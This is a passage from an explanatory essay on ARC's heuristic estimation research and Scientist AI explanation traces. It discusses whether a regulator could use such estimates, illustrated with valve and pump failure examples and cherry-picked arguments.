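In 2025, ARC began trying to match or beat random sampling with such estimates, as described in *Competing with sampling*. The best published results are for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) used an improved form of cumulant propagation to follow the distribution of values from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. They tested networks with 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, the squared error of their best versions was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling for the same amount of computation. With four layers it was 10 to 100 times smaller, and with eight the most detailed versions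 did worse than sampling.

The new method was also used to estimate how often an output would exceed a high threshold, with about as much computation as 5,695 random tests. With that many tests, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The new method had a typical error below 30 per cent for events a hundred times rarer, about 1 in 570,000. Sampling would need roughly six million tests for the same accuracy.

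A regulator can't apply these figures to a company's posterior estimator, because trained networks have structure that random ones lack. The errors are also averages over many random networks, so the error for any one network could be larger. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

ARC's first empirical paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Language Model Outputs*, studied a simple version of the problem for language models, in which the model outputs only its most likely next token. Nobody can yet predict what large models can do from their internals. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in August 2026, wrote in *Returning to ARC* that this is true of GPT-5.6 even for how often it will solve simple, randomly generated maths problems. To find that rate, people have to run the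 model and count the problems it solves.

Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations of such behaviour exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is practical. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers at about 10 per cent. ARC has opened a contest for outsiders to improve its algorithms for random networks.

A trained network's weights alone may not be enough to find an explanation. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no fast analysis reveals more than the program's inputs and outputs. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record the network's structure as it forms. This approach suits a developer examining its own model better than a regulator that receives a finished network from a company it doesn't trust.

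### Explanations that shorten a proof

An explanation can also make a proof shorter. Suppose a network monitors 100 valves, adds up a weight for each sticky one, and raises an alarm when the total is high enough. A proof that it never misses a dangerous combination could check all $2^{100}$ combinations of sticky valves. But if every weight is the same, only the number of sticky valves matters, so the proof needs to check only 101 cases, from 0 to 100. A proof that uses an explanation in this way is called a *compact proof*.

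Trained weights are rarely identical. Suppose half are 0.01 above the average and half are 0.01 below. The proof has to cover the case where all 50 valves with high weights are sticky and the rest are sound, which shifts the total by 0.5. If each valve is independently sticky half the time, the typical shift is only 0.05, and an upward shift of 0.2 or more occurs about once in 25,000 combinations. A safety margin of 0.2 is therefore too small for the proof but might satisfy someone who accepts a small probability of error. In a deep network, each layer adds a worst case, and the gap between the worst-case and typical shifts can become much wider. A heuristic argument can avoid adding up worst cases because it can rest on the presumption that the small deviations are unrelated, which isn't allowed in a proof.

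### The Predictor's explanation trace

Scientist AI offers a different kind of explanation, an *explanation trace*, which lists the statements that the Explainer proposed while the Predictor worked out its answer. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a proof sketch, which can justify more confidence in a conjecture than an immediate guess can.

A mathematician can try to turn a proof sketch into a proof. For the relief valve, the trace might contain the statement "the valve is sticky", which the regulator can check by inspecting the valve. The regulator can also look for statements that contradict each other or the maintenance records, and notice that the trace omits corrosion.

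The statement doesn't determine the number, however, as the figures from the earlier valve examples show:

| Probability that the valve is sticky | Resulting chance of a spill |
|---|---|
| 0.4 (correct after a late opening) | 8.1% |
| 0.1 (the test ignored) | 2.1% |
| 0.018 (the two late-opening chances swapped) | 0.46% |

The same sentence would be equally plausible with each of the three rows. If the company also discloses the probabilities, the regulator can check the weighted average, but the Predictor supplied those probabilities too. If the Predictor answered directly, an explanation requested afterwards played no part in producing the number.

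A heuristic estimator would be stronger evidence in this respect. Its program is fixed and public, so the regulator could feed in the same arguments and get the same estimate, then add an argument about corrosion and see how much the estimate changes. With a trace, only the network connects the statements to the number, and the regulator is trying to check the network.

### The missing argument

A valid proof is equally good whoever chose it, but heuristic arguments can be selected to push an estimate up or down, even when each argument is correct. Someone who wanted a high count of twin primes could present only the argument about division by 2 and get 12,490. Someone who wanted a low count could present only the argument about division by 3 and get about 4,690. The pump company could even more easily get 1 in 10,000 by leaving out the shared power supply and relying on the presumption of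 independence.

Christiano and colleagues show that inviting an opponent to supply the missing arguments can fail to correct an estimate. In a simplified version of their example, a total has 300 hidden terms, of which 100 are +2 and 200 are −1, so the true total is zero. The estimator counts each hidden term as zero, the average. One side reveals a +2 on each turn and the other a −1. After 100 turns each, the estimate is +100, because each argument for a high total moves it further than each argument for a low one. The estimate returns to zero once the remaining terms are revealed. In their version, which has infinitely many terms, it grows without limit although the true total is finite.

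They reply that the estimates are still reasonable when nobody has selected the arguments to mislead. Otherwise, a reader has to consider how the producer chose them, which the estimator can't do. They also think the problem may be confined to badly behaved quantities like this total. For most others, they hope that after one good set of arguments, no further argument could move the estimate far. They accept that the whole project would be in question if cherry-picking affected ordinary quantities just as badly.

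That hope doesn't help the regulator with the pumps. The estimate settles near 1 in 200 once the estimator has the argument about the power supply, but the figure of 1 in 10,000 doesn't indicate that an argument is missing. The regulator would have to search for arguments itself. ARC hopes to automate this search, which would help if the regulator could run it with access to the network and its training.

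Records can sometimes expose the omission. If both pumps really fail on 1 day in 200, there is a 95 per cent chance of seeing a joint failure within 600 days, compared with about 6 per cent if the company is right. But if the company claims a chance of one in a billion a day and the true chance is one in ten million, an equally reliable test at one plant would take about 82,000 years.
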